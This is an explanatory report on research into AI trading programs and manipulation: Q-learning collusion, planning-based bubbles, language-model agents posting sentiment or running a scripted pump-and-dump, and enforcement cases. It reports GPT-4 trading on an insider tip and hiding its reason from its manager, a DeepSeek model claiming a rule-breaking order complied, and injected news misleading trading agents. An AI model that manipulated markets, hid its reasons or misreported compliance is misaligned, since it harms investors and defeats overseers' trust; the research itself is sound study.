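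The programs in the study moved their estimates by only 1% at a time, so one loss mattered much less. But the noise was large compared with the differences in profit they had to learn. If the asset is worth 2 and the other program buys 125 shares, buying 167 shares earns about 7 more than buying 125. A typical random order at σᵤ = 100 changes the profit on 167 shares by about 33.

Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the program cuts good strategies along with bad ones, and they nickname the result "artificial stupidity". These mistakes help both programs because neither competes hard. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs end up "not acting aggressively, and in the long run, it's good for them".

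For the three noise levels below, the competitive profit works out at about 49 per program and the cartel profit at 55.

| Noise (σᵤ) | Average profit of each program | Result for information-insensitive investors | Result for noise traders |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | about 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | about 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | about 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion was weakest between these extremes, where there was too much noise for punishment to work and too little for bad luck to distort learning much. Dou and colleagues describe above-competitive profits at every noise level. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein summarises the same study differently, saying that the programs collude at low and high noise but not in the middle. On either account, making it easier to learn does not always increase collusion, because reducing noise in a very noisy market at first makes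 the programs compete harder.

### Is this manipulation?

Colluding programs limit their trading rather than push the price as manipulators do. When an asset is worth 2, competition raises its price to 1.67, but a perfect cartel raises it only to 1.50. Collusion therefore leaves the price further from the true value, and Dou and colleagues find that it also makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative. But the programs still buy an underpriced asset and move its price toward its true value.

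Pirrong defines manipulation as conduct that intentionally moves prices away from their competitive level. Collusion meets the part of this definition about prices, but it does not create a false impression of demand or depend on anyone following the price. The programs could not have carried out a pump-and-dump in this market, because every asset pays its true value at the end of the period and they have no chance to sell it to followers first.

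Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead of intent. Under their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by trading differently.

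That definition fits the low-noise programs well, because the threat of lower profits deters them from deviating. Brown's objection has more force at high noise, where there is no threat and each program has failed to learn what would be profitable. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the high-noise behavior might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term in their 2020 study of pricing programs, but they argue that the effects on profits and market quality are largely the same.

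The choice of word matters legally, because cartel enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, but it doesn't change how much the investors lose.

### How planning differs from basic Q-learning

The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), is the one behind the Knowledge at Wharton article mentioned at the start. Dou describes a market where informed programs trade with feedback traders and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bet against wrong prices but have limited means to correct them.

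Goldstein calls the method in the first study "reactive Q-learning" because the program only responds to past outcomes. It can take later rewards into account only after experiencing them. In the earlier spoofing example, the estimate for the large buy order rose only when the program placed that order again after a profitable sale. If a scheme takes 20 steps, the value of the final sale has to pass back through the estimates for all the earlier steps, and noise or another program's experiments can interrupt this process at any point.

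A program that plans also has a model, a set of predictions about how each action will change its situation. It can use the model to evaluate a sequence of trades before trying it:

1. Buying now will raise the price.
2. The higher price will bring in feedback traders, who will raise it further.
3. Selling at that point will earn more than the purchase cost.

The program can combine these predictions even if it learned them on separate occasions. It can therefore estimate a high value for an early purchase before it has ever completed a pump-and-dump.

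Planning helps only if the model it relies on is roughly right. The rival method in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment also calculated its trades in advance, but lost heavily whenever its estimate of trading costs was negative.

### Why partners in a bubble are hard to keep

A group that inflates a price faces two obstacles, which Dou calls time inconsistency and weak punishment. Both arise in the earlier example with linear impact and feedback traders. Suppose two traders each pay 204 for two of the four shares, raising the price from 100 to 104. Feedback traders then push it to 107.

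If the two traders sell together, they receive an average of 105 per share and each earns 6. If one sells first, it gets an average of 106 and earns 8, while the other gets 104 and earns 4. Both prefer the joint plan when they start buying, but once the price is high, each wants to sell before the other, a problem called time inconsistency. A trader who expects this has less reason to join at the beginning.

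Punishment is weak if someone breaks the plan early. If one trader buys two shares and the other buys none, the price rises much less, and the trader who stayed out loses nothing if it falls again. In the first study, the programs earned money from their information every period, so they could always punish a deviation by competing some of that profit away. When no large bubble forms, there is little extra profit to compete away. The remaining punishment is to refuse to join the next bubble, which also costs the trader who refuses.

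Programs with planning modules overcame both problems without communicating. When the asset's true value rose, they bought together and pushed the price above that value, and feedback traders then bought too. The programs then sold together, and the price returned to the true value in a fall that Goldstein (2026) describes as "crash-like". The programs could also run the scheme in reverse, pushing a price too low and then buying.

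Dou attributes the coordination to "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the price triggers in the first study but takes more to sustain because the behaviour is more complex. A single trigger only has to detect whether somebody traded too much in the last period, whereas a bubble needs coordination while the price rises and while it falls.

Basic Q-learning programs in the same market did not follow this path, Goldstein reports.

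The planning programs settled on these strategies when feedback trading was strong. Dou states that condition only in words, but the four-share example can illustrate it. If followers raise the price further by a fraction f of the first rise, the four shares sell for an average of 4f more than they cost, and the joint profit before trading costs is 16f. With a spread of 1, trading costs are 4, so the scheme is profitable only if f exceeds 0.25. Arbitrageurs reduce f by selling as the price rises, and the scheme fails if they sell enough. In a real market, the threshold would depend on trading costs and on how long followers keep buying.

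### How far to trust the results

The programs in the first study needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods of training to settle. If each period took one second on an exchange open six and a half hours a day, training would take about 3.4 to 8,500 years.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. They also counted the programs as settled only after every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods in a row, so profits could have risen above the competitive level much earlier.

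Simulators solve only part of the problem. A firm can train its program against copies of that program, but punishment works only if the other firm's program responds to prices in a compatible way, which separate training doesn't guarantee.

The main experiments also had only two informed programs. In experiments with up to nine, collusion weakened as the number of programs grew, though in the low-noise market this held only from four programs upwards. The theory predicts this weakening, since each program gets a smaller share of the joint profit when there are more of them.

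#### The range of possible orders

Dou and colleagues built the range of possible orders around the two benchmarks, so the programs' choices were narrow. When the asset was worth 2, the 15 possible orders ran from about 121 to 171 shares. Two programs that picked orders from this range at random would achieve about 68% of the cartel gain, so a high score alone does not show that the programs learned to collude.

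The evidence is better at low noise, because the same programs competed fully once they lost access to the last price. The result at σᵤ = 100 is harder to judge, because an average profit of "about 54" could mean anything from about 76% to 92% of the cartel gain, and the lower end is not far above random choice. At σᵤ = 250, the reported profit corresponds to about 92% of the cartel gain. Bad luck did make the programs more cautious there than random choice would have.

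#### Identical programs

In the main experiments, all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues report that collusion survives a broad range of settings, but the settings affect profits. In a March 2025 version of the paper, they found that programs using price triggers needed a suitable balance between experimenting and updating to earn high collusive profits. When collusion came from over-pruning, programs that forgot past results faster earned more because their estimates were more biased.

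A better program should be able to break this second kind of collusion. Dou and colleagues state in the July 2024 version that it works provided the traders "use equally naive algorithms". A program that learned the true value of large orders would place them and take profits from the other traders.

The March 2025 version argues in reply to this that if one firm upgraded, the others would have to follow and all would end up with minimal profits, so the firms have a reason to keep their programs basic. But as in any cartel, the first firm to break ranks, here by upgrading, would still gain for a while, and its rivals might not notice, since firms keep their algorithms secret. Collusion that depends on poor learning will probably become less common as trading programs improve, unless many firms buy the same program from one supplier.

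### Which harms needed planning?

Basic Q-learning was enough to make programs hold back from competing. They built a bubble together only when they could plan. The bubble is the more dangerous result because it makes prices more volatile and draws feedback traders into buying at inflated prices.

A program can pump and dump without a planning module. Mizuta's fixed lists of instructions did it, and so did Zhou and colleagues' small neural network. In both cases, an evolutionary search scored each strategy on its total result, so it didn't have to work out which purchase had made which sale profitable. Both also traded alone, so there was no partner who might sell first.

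Planning seems to matter most when separate programs, each rewarded for its own profit, have to keep to a long sequence of trades. But this conclusion rests on one comparison, and the basic programs may have failed partly because they lacked information. In the first study, removing one price from the inputs ended collusion at low noise, and adding a longer price history strengthened collusion. So basic programs with more inputs might get further towards a joint bubble than those in the second study did.

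A firm could also avoid unreliable partners by running several programs and rewarding each for the firm's total profit. In the example with two traders, the total is 12 whether they sell together or one sells first, so neither program would gain by cheating. Together they would act like one large trader, and a large trader has been able to manipulate simulated markets without planning.

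## What do language models add?

The programs in the earlier experiments mostly found manipulative trades by search or by trial and error. A language model can skip much of that because its training text includes court cases, exchange rules and accounts of old frauds, so it can describe a pump-and-dump before it has placed any orders. It can also write messages that change what other traders believe. The same training may also make manipulation less likely, because the model can recognise a scheme as illegal and decline to take part.

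### A trading program that writes posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd connected a reinforcement learning program to a language model. The program uses a refined version of DDPG, the method Tsaknaki and colleagues used in their volatility experiment. It takes as input its current holding, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book. About every 30 seconds, it outputs two numbers. The first sets how many shares to buy or sell, with the program's position limited to 1,000 shares held or sold short. The second sets a sentiment towards the stock, between −1 and 1.

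A request to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, describes the mood in a phrase such as "extremely negative". Llama then writes a social media post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst, and the post is added to a feed of posts that Byrd had generated from real order records.

The program's target is a second trader, which reads a random sample of the feed about once a minute. A separate model labels each post positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence score. The sentiment trader, which never learns from its results, adds up the scores for each label and trades in the direction of the one with the highest total, assuming the price will follow the sentiment of the posts.

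The experiment added both traders' orders to a replay of all Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one index fund from five days. As in Byrd's spoofing experiment, the program's reward depended only on money, and the program was not told what effect its second number had.

Byrd reports that posting raised the program's profit by 50% on average, which matches the paper's detailed results. Across the nine securities, the program earned an average of about $533 per session without posts and $803 with them. Its profit rose for seven of the nine. The sentiment trader's average loss grew by 14%, from about $17 to about $20.

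The sentiment trader lost less than $3 more, while the program gained $270 more. Nearly all the extra gain must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the replayed orders, and the people who placed those orders couldn't react to a changed price.

Luck could also explain the $270 gap, since results for a single stock often varied by $2,000 or more between trials. If all 180 trials in each condition count as independent, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Both conditions used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might give a clearer answer. Byrd also tested the program on the data it had trained on. In a separate test without the sentiment trader, its average profit fell from over $500 on the training hour to about $20 on a later half-hour.

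The experiment is therefore better evidence that a program can find this kind of manipulation than of how much the program would earn from it. The manipulation also required little understanding from the language model. Llama had no goal and no information about the program's holdings. One of its posts described a sale of 10,000 shares that hadn't happened and accused other traders of a pump-and-dump. These mistakes didn't hurt the program's trading, because the sentiment trader used only the mood of each post. Byrd suggests replacing the sentiment trader with one that learns, which might start to ignore a manipulated feed.

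### A scheme that needs no training

Byrd's program had to learn that the mood of its posts mattered, whereas a general language model can carry out a pump-and-dump from a written description. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten agents, all based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agents could trade, send public and private messages, and launch new tokens whose prices depended on the agents' trades.

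In the run the paper reconstructs, a wealthy agent created a token called MOON and privately asked another agent to promote it. The promoter publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise while privately planning to sell within a few rounds. A third agent bought the token and cited the promoter's analysis as a reason. One round later, after the other two had announced their own sales, the third agent sold half of its holding. The creator eventually got rid of its whole holding.

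The researchers had written this scheme into the agents' roles. They told the wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they made the small investors responsive to confident messages. The model chose the wording, the trades and the timing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is misuse of a model and that the model didn't discover the scheme itself. Their records also don't establish that any agent lost money because of it. But Haiku needed only its instructions to produce a pump-and-dump, without the 15 million trials that Mizuta's genetic algorithm took to arrive at one.

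### What models do with an ordinary profit goal

Giving a model only a profit goal is a better test of autonomous manipulation. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) put language models into Kyle's market, which Dou and colleagues had used in their first study. Their prompt contained a plain description of the market, an instruction to maximize total profit and a list of the last 30 periods, with no mention of competition or collusion.

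Tran and Yu then tested whether the traders punished each other for deviating, because the threat of punishment keeps members of a cartel cooperating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared the other trader's next orders in the two versions. In a real cartel, the other trader would respond aggressively enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

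The paper highlights detailed results for three models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B, and none of them showed a detectable response. Some traded as little as a cartel would, but nobody was enforcing that restraint. In a related game where firms set prices, most language model agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Only one of the nine agents, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut, and only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

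In the same test, Q-learning programs in a low-noise version of the trading market responded to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. Price triggers may therefore protect a cartel less well than the results of Dou and colleagues suggest, although the two studies differ in their settings.

Agents that can send messages can coordinate more easily. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents set prices in a simulated goods market and could talk to each other. Without being told to cooperate, they followed each other's price rises step by step in one case and agreed to fix prices from the outset in another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Agrawal and colleagues (2025), whose artificial sellers colluded more in auctions when they could message each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren,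 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulatory oversight reduced collusion in those auctions, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

The evidence on whether language models collude on prices is mixed. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) cites an earlier competition between simulated vending businesses in which leading models formed price cartels, but its own agents undercut each other until they were selling below cost. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that auction markets of language models approached the competitive outcome less well than markets of people did. An uncompetitive price can therefore come from poor trading as well as from a cartel.

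A profit goal can also lead current models to break trading rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3 a simulated account of $100,000 and a set of rules, including rules on price limits, short selling and resale. Between 8% and 12% of their orders broke one of these rules. All three models submitted more invalid orders when the prompt asked for maximum profit than when it asked for good returns within the rules. An aggressive persona also raised the share of invalid orders, which for Astra was 14.6%, compared with 3.2% with a conservative persona. Asking the models to seek profit while avoiding detection made no consistent difference.

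Some of these orders were probably mistakes, because the prompt left out some of the information needed to check them. None could have succeeded as manipulation, since the simulator fixed all prices in advance. A pump-and-dump can't work in Kyle's market either. The absence of manipulation in these two experiments is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do in a market where manipulation was profitable.

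### Will the model decline?

In the best-known early experiment on illegal trading by a language model, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. As Ren and colleagues recount, GPT-4 used the tip more often than not, and it usually hid its reason for trading from its manager. It still used the tip occasionally under the strictest ban on illegal trading that the researchers tried.

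*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models given legitimate trading tasks triggered no conduct alerts except for trades with their own orders. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 outright to design a manipulation, it declined all 240 times.

Outright requests are the easiest to refuse. Haiku 4.5 carried out its role in the MOON scheme, perhaps because it is a different model or because the instructions came as roles in a simulated exchange. In Byrd's experiment, Llama had little reason to refuse, because each request was for an ordinary opinionated post and a separate program did the trading.

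When a model manipulates a market on its own, there is no request to refuse, so to decline it would have to notice that trades it had chosen for profit add up to a scheme. Luo and colleagues tested a related skill by showing models sequences of up to nine orders and asking whether a marked order was part of a manipulation. They used the F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the model misses no manipulation and raises no false alarms. Astra, Fable, Kimi and a DeepSeek model scored between 75% and 84% on spoofing. On pump-and-dump, Kimi scored 71% and the other three scored 37% to 46%. A simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled orders scored 77%.

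Unlike the language models, the classifier had examples to learn from. A trading model would also have information about its own plans that an outside monitor lacks. Still, being able to define a pump-and-dump is different from being able to spot one in a list of trades.

A language model may place an order even after identifying a problem with it. In an earlier run of Luo and colleagues' simulation, a DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, far beyond the daily limit of 10%. It still submitted an order to sell at that price and added that the order complied with all the rules.

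### When the followers are language models too

A manipulator needs other traders to mislead, and these may increasingly be AI systems too. The broker Robinhood, for example, now lets customers connect AI agents that trade for them.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how often invented news changes such an agent's decision. In a benchmark of about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, invented news changed the decision 62% of the time on average, while attempts to override the agent's instructions worked only 14% of the time. An affected agent typically committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but false reports also worked on stronger models, including GPT-5.

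The test behind the 62% figure counted a change in the number of shares, even if the agent still traded in the same direction. In AutoRedTrader, another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, only 26.7% of the false items changed a trade.

The bigger concern is that many agents read the same feeds and run on the same few models. Some human investors will believe a rumour and others won't, but a post that fools one agent will probably fool its copies at the same moment, so a manipulator needs only one falsehood to make them all trade on it.

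Wang and Saxena infer this from tests of individual agents, whose orders didn't move prices. The square-root formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If 1,000 agents each spent $16,000 on a stock with $160 million in daily trading, they would account for a tenth of the day's volume. With a daily volatility of 2% and Y at 0.5, the price would rise by about 0.3%. The effect would be larger in a thinly traded stock or if other traders joined in.

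Language models seem harder to mislead through prices alone. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found that the models relied mainly on their private information instead of following the market. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) placed language models in a type of experimental market known for producing bubbles among people, and the models didn't reliably produce large ones.

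These results conflict less than they appear to, because an agent that trusts information more than the crowd is a poor target for someone who only buys to start a rise, but a good target for someone who can plant false information. The traders in Henning and colleagues' market also knew the asset's fundamental value. With a real company, they would have to estimate it, partly from the news.

### What a language model still has to learn

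A general model has language, one of the five abilities in the first section, from the start. It can also write a plan with several steps and follow it, as the agents in the MOON scheme did. Its ability to anticipate other traders is uneven. Haiku's promoter wrote for an audience it expected to buy, but the traders Tran and Yu tested mostly ignored their rivals.

Market impact and noise are harder for a language model to handle, because it needs measurements as well as general knowledge. It can learn from its training text that buying raises prices, but not how far its next order will move a particular stock or whether yesterday's small profit was luck.

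In Tran and Yu's trading market, models differed in how well they used information about their own effect on prices. A score of 0 means traders order as much as competitors would, and 1 means they order as little as a cartel would. A trader who allows for this effect should score the same in a thin market, where orders move the price a lot, as in a deep one. Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in the thin market and 1.37 in the deep one.

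With two traders, those scores correspond to orders about 2.3 times the competitive size in the thin market and about two-thirds of it in the deep one. If an asset is worth 2 and its average value is 1, orders 2.3 times the competitive size would push the price to about 2.5, and the traders would lose money. Qwen3-8B could therefore distort a price badly without gaining from it. In the deep market, its orders were small like a cartel's, but only because it hadn't adjusted them enough to the market's depth.

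GPT-5.5 scored 0.04 and 0.01, almost exactly the competitive level in both markets, without any training on the task. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) used fixed rules to set order prices because language models were weak at numerical reasoning. Stronger models now seem able to account for a simple price impact when they have a description of the market and some past results. A manipulator would also need to know how price impact departs from a straight line, fades or changes during the day, and no prompt can reliably describe this for a real stock.

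Evidence on this point is scarce. Ren and colleagues note that researchers almost never measure the price impact of language models' orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies and lists market impact among the field's main bottlenecks. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems in its core group had explicit transaction costs.

A developer could train a language model further on its trading profits, but such a model doesn't explore as a basic Q-learning program does. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, a price war would have stopped a rival from cheating and earned back its cost. Small language models trained by reinforcement learning never learned to wage one, because they rarely tried. Q-learning programs, which try every action, learned to do so slowly. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the language models learned to wage them, but mostly in situations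 like those in the forced examples.

A language model's training could make manipulation either easier or harder for it to learn. The model might need far fewer trials than Mizuta's search did if its training text makes a pump-and-dump an obvious thing to try. But if its developers have trained it to avoid such trades, it may never gather evidence that they are profitable.

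## Do the simulated results carry over to real markets?

Every experiment so far gave the program something to exploit, such as trend-followers, traders who read the order book, or a fixed rule for how orders move the price, and none of these changed when exploited.

A manipulator can use a fixed strategy to exploit traders whose habits don't change. In the earlier example with feedback traders, the manipulator earns 12. If the followers learn from their losses and halve their response each time, the profit falls to 6 on the second round trip and 3 on the third. If a spread also adds costs of 4 per round trip, only the first two make money. A program that needs fifty attempts to find the scheme would find it too late, but one that could predict the followers' reaction might still profit from the first two round trips. How capable a manipulator has to be therefore depends largely on how predictable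 the other traders are.

| What the program exploits | Fixed habit in the experiments | Closest real counterpart | What could end the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-followers (Mizuta; Zhou and colleagues) | Buying after a rise | Momentum funds, some retail investors | Losses, or better-informed traders who sell into the rise |
| Order-book readers (Byrd; Cartea and colleagues) | Treating waiting orders as real demand | High-speed trading firms | Ignoring orders that are likely to vanish |
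| An impact rule (Tsaknaki and colleagues) | The same formula for every order | None that is exact | Traders who notice unusual buying |
| A reader of social media (Byrd) | Trading on the mood of posts | Programs that trade on news | Checking who wrote the posts |
| A benchmark (Shearer and colleagues) | A contract that pays according to a published price | Closing prices, price feeds for loans | Rewriting the contract or the benchmark |

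A benchmark is the easiest of these to rely on, because it can't become suspicious. It stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

### A simple robot among people

A very simple program can mislead human traders too, although they are harder to predict than simulated ones. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market* (2009), Veiga and Vorsatz had 12 people trade an asset worth either 100 or 220, and only three of them knew which. In some of the markets, a robot bought ten shares early in each five-minute round and sold them later. The robot had no information about the asset's value and did not learn from its trades.

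*Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero, 2026) reports that when the asset was worth 100, its average price was 183 with the robot and 132 without it. Some uninformed people had taken the robot's purchases as a sign of good news and bought too. When the asset was worth 220, the robot made no difference.

The trading rules help explain this asymmetry. Nobody could sell borrowed shares, and each person started with only two, so the three insiders had six shares to sell to push an inflated price down, while the robot alone bought ten. But when the price was too low, the insiders had more than enough cash to buy every share in the market.

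*Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008) describes a larger experiment with 432 students and an asset worth 125, 375 or 525. In the markets with a robot, the students knew that an uninformed robot was trading but not how it traded. In one version of the experiment, four of the 12 students in each market knew the asset's exact value. In the others, either six or all 12 received a partial clue, such as that the asset was not worth 375.

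The robot significantly raised the average price only when four people knew the exact value and that value was 125. The average was 303 with the robot and 234 without it. By the end of the round, most of the gap had closed, and the rest was not statistically significant. Veiga and Vorsatz argue that people take early buying seriously only if the buyer might know the exact value. The robot's purchases were also smaller relative to this market. It bought ten shares, while participants held 48, compared with 24 in the market with two values. The four insiders had 16 shares to sell.

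With the same program, rules and information, the robot did well in three groups that included exact insiders and poorly in the other three, so its success depended on the people in the group.

Veiga and Vorsatz conclude that the manipulation was profitable. The robot earned between 1,391 and 1,502 per round, compared with 1,367 for not trading. But it also sold the four shares it had started with, and prices in these markets were usually above the shares' value. When all 12 people had partial clues, the average price was about 392 and the average value about 342. Selling four shares at that price brings in about 200 more than keeping them, yet the robot's total gain was only 135. The same calculation gives a similar result for the other two versions. The robot therefore probably lost money on the ten shares it bought and resold, just as it lost money on average in the market with two values.

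Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero rebuilt the two-value laboratory market with programmed traders, which allows a direct comparison with people. The programmed traders differed in traits such as anxiety and experience, and their rules were adjusted after early versions failed to match people's behaviour. In the final version, the robot raised the price by about 8 when the asset was worth 100 and by 30 when it was worth 220. With human traders, it had raised the price by 51 in the first case and lowered it by 1 in the second. Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero consider their results consistent with the original experiment, but their simulated market was most open to manipulation when the asset was worth 220, the case in which the human market had resisted it.

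### Why manipulators failed in another laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter got a different result in 2006. As Veiga and Vorsatz describe the experiment, some traders received extra pay that depended on the median price. These traders bid more, but the others offset their bids, and prices were as accurate as they were without the manipulators.

Information was more widely spread in that market. Every trader had a partial clue, so nobody had to rely entirely on prices to guess the asset's value. When Veiga and Vorsatz gave all 12 people partial clues, the robot also failed to move prices significantly. This suggests that the spread of information explains much of the difference between the two laboratories' results.

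Knowing the direction of the manipulation probably mattered too. The traders in the 2006 experiment knew that some others wanted a higher price, so they could distrust high bids. Veiga and Vorsatz's students knew about the robot but didn't know it would start by buying.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, use a model to show that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. The manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. They adjust for the target they expect on average, so that average doesn't affect the price. The remaining uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, because the manipulator is willing to trade at bad prices. More traders then have reason to study the asset, which can make prices more accurate on average.

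*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* reports an experiment in which outsiders used market prices to forecast an asset's value. Some traders stood to gain from influencing these forecasts and tried to do so, but there was no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

These results are reassuring for markets where many people know something about the asset and have the money to act on it. They are less reassuring for a small company that nobody studies, or for a scheme that can work even if the wrong price lasts only a few seconds.

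### Simple programs and plain trades in real markets

Enforcement cases show that some real traders and rules are predictable enough for very simple methods.

Michael Coscia's programs exploited traders who read the order book. According to the appeals court's 2017 opinion in *United States v. Coscia*, a programmer built them to Coscia's specification in 2011. They placed a small order on one side of a futures market and much larger orders on the other side, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of the small orders traded but only 0.08% of the large ones. The programs earned about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. The court upheld Coscia's conviction.

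Coscia came up with the idea and the rules for cancelling orders, and used software to carry them out at high speed. He made roughly $28,000 per trading day across many futures markets, while Byrd's program made about $121,000 a day in a single simulated stock. The order sizes and markets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the simulated traders may well have been easier to exploit than the real ones.

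Athena Capital's program, Gravy, relied on a position that gained when its trades moved the closing price. According to the SEC's 2014 order, Athena first arranged to buy or sell shares at the close. Gravy then traded the other way, and its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks during the last seconds of the day. People at Athena designed the method and chose when to use it. The firm paid a penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

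In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg exploited a lending rule at Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform run by automatic contracts. The platform let customers borrow against the current market value of their positions. Eisenberg held a position that gained value when the platform's own token, MNGO, rose, and he bought MNGO on other exchanges. The price rose by 1,300% in 20 minutes, according to Elijah Phillips in *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Overturned in Landmark Mango Markets Case*. Eisenberg then borrowed over $100 million from the platform, according to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025). TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that he later returned $67 million and maintained that his trades were legal.

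A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, but a judge overturned all three verdicts in May 2025. The judge overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Venable explains that prosecutors had justified their choice of district by pointing to a Manhattan vendor's staff, who helped identify the manipulation, and to an investor elsewhere in the district who couldn't withdraw money.

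The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he hadn't told the platform anything false. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge as saying that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the government could still retry the two commodities charges. Prosecutors later appealed the acquittal.

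The ruling did not make the price rise legitimate. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the MNGO trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed.

A large enough trade can do something similar in the currency market, one of the world's busiest. In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld the commodities fraud conviction of Neil Phillips, a former hedge fund manager. Phillips had bought his fund an option that would pay $20 million if the South African rand reached a set level against the dollar before the option expired. In the night after Christmas Day 2017, he had a bank sell about $725 million for rand until the exchange rate crossed that level.

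The price movements in these cases were real, so the opportunities that simulations assume do exist, at least sometimes. But the software didn't have to learn anything, because in each case a person had already found the weakness. In the last three, that person or firm also set up the position that made exploiting it profitable. A program that started with only a profit goal would have to find the weakness and set up the position itself.

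### Thin markets and thin moments

Manipulators seem to prefer markets with little trading. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) collected 142 SEC cases brought between 1990 and 2001. Nearly half involved stocks traded outside the exchanges, where companies are usually small and trading is light. Many of the manipulators were company insiders, brokers or large shareholders, who have advantages that a trading program lacks. The sample is also biased towards schemes that the SEC could detect and prove, and a crude scheme in a tiny stock may be easier to spot than a subtle one in a large company.

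The square-root formula shows why a thin market is also an easier place to learn. A $100,000 purchase in a stock that trades $1 billion a day is 0.01% of the volume. With Y at 0.5, it moves the price by 0.5% of a typical day's movement. In a stock that trades $1 million a day, the same purchase is 10% of the volume and moves the price by about 16% of a typical day's movement. The program would need only about a thousandth as many trials in the thinner stock, because the effect is about 32 times as large relative to the noise and the number of trials needed falls with the square of that ratio. This assumes that the formula holds in very thin stocks, where it is harder to test.

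Thin markets also have wide spreads and few buyers, so a manipulator may pay a lot to buy shares and struggle to sell them. Because the possible profit is small too, a firm with billions to invest has little reason to train a program on such stocks, though a small trader might find it worthwhile.

A busy market can also become thin for a short time. Gravy traded in the last seconds of the day, and Phillips traded on a holiday night. A program that can choose when to trade might learn that its orders have more effect then, even if no one explains why.

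### What the simulations leave out

A program's mistakes while learning cost money in a real market but not in a simulator. In the simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, a single round trip at the maximum trade size could wipe out the profit from about 56,000 successful ones. If that happened on an exchange, the firm running the program would probably switch it off.

Capital is another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues' neural network held about 15% of the tradable shares at its peak and earned roughly 4% a year. A firm that borrowed the money at 4% interest would have earned nothing. In the United States, investors must publicly disclose owning more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, so rivals would often learn about such a large holding.

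Rivals could then exploit the manipulator's fixed habits, just as it exploits those of trend-followers. The network repeated a cycle of about 222 days, so a trader who recognised the cycle could buy early in it and sell just before the network did. To stay profitable against such rivals, the network would have to vary its trades or keep learning.

Surveillance is missing from most of the experiments too. Coscia's orders left an obvious pattern, because almost none of the large ones traded. An exchange can look for such patterns, and it knows which firm sent each order, while other traders usually don't. But even a good detector produces many false alarms in a large market. At the error rate of Byrd's recogniser, a billion sequences would produce about 72,000, and real trading is more varied than simulated trading.

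Penalties also come too late for the program to learn from them. Athena paid its fine about five years after its trades, and Coscia was convicted four years after the spoofing. A program that receives its reward at the end of each day would learn that the scheme worked. A possible fine can affect the program only if its developers act on it, for instance by limiting the program's orders or subtracting a penalty from its reward.

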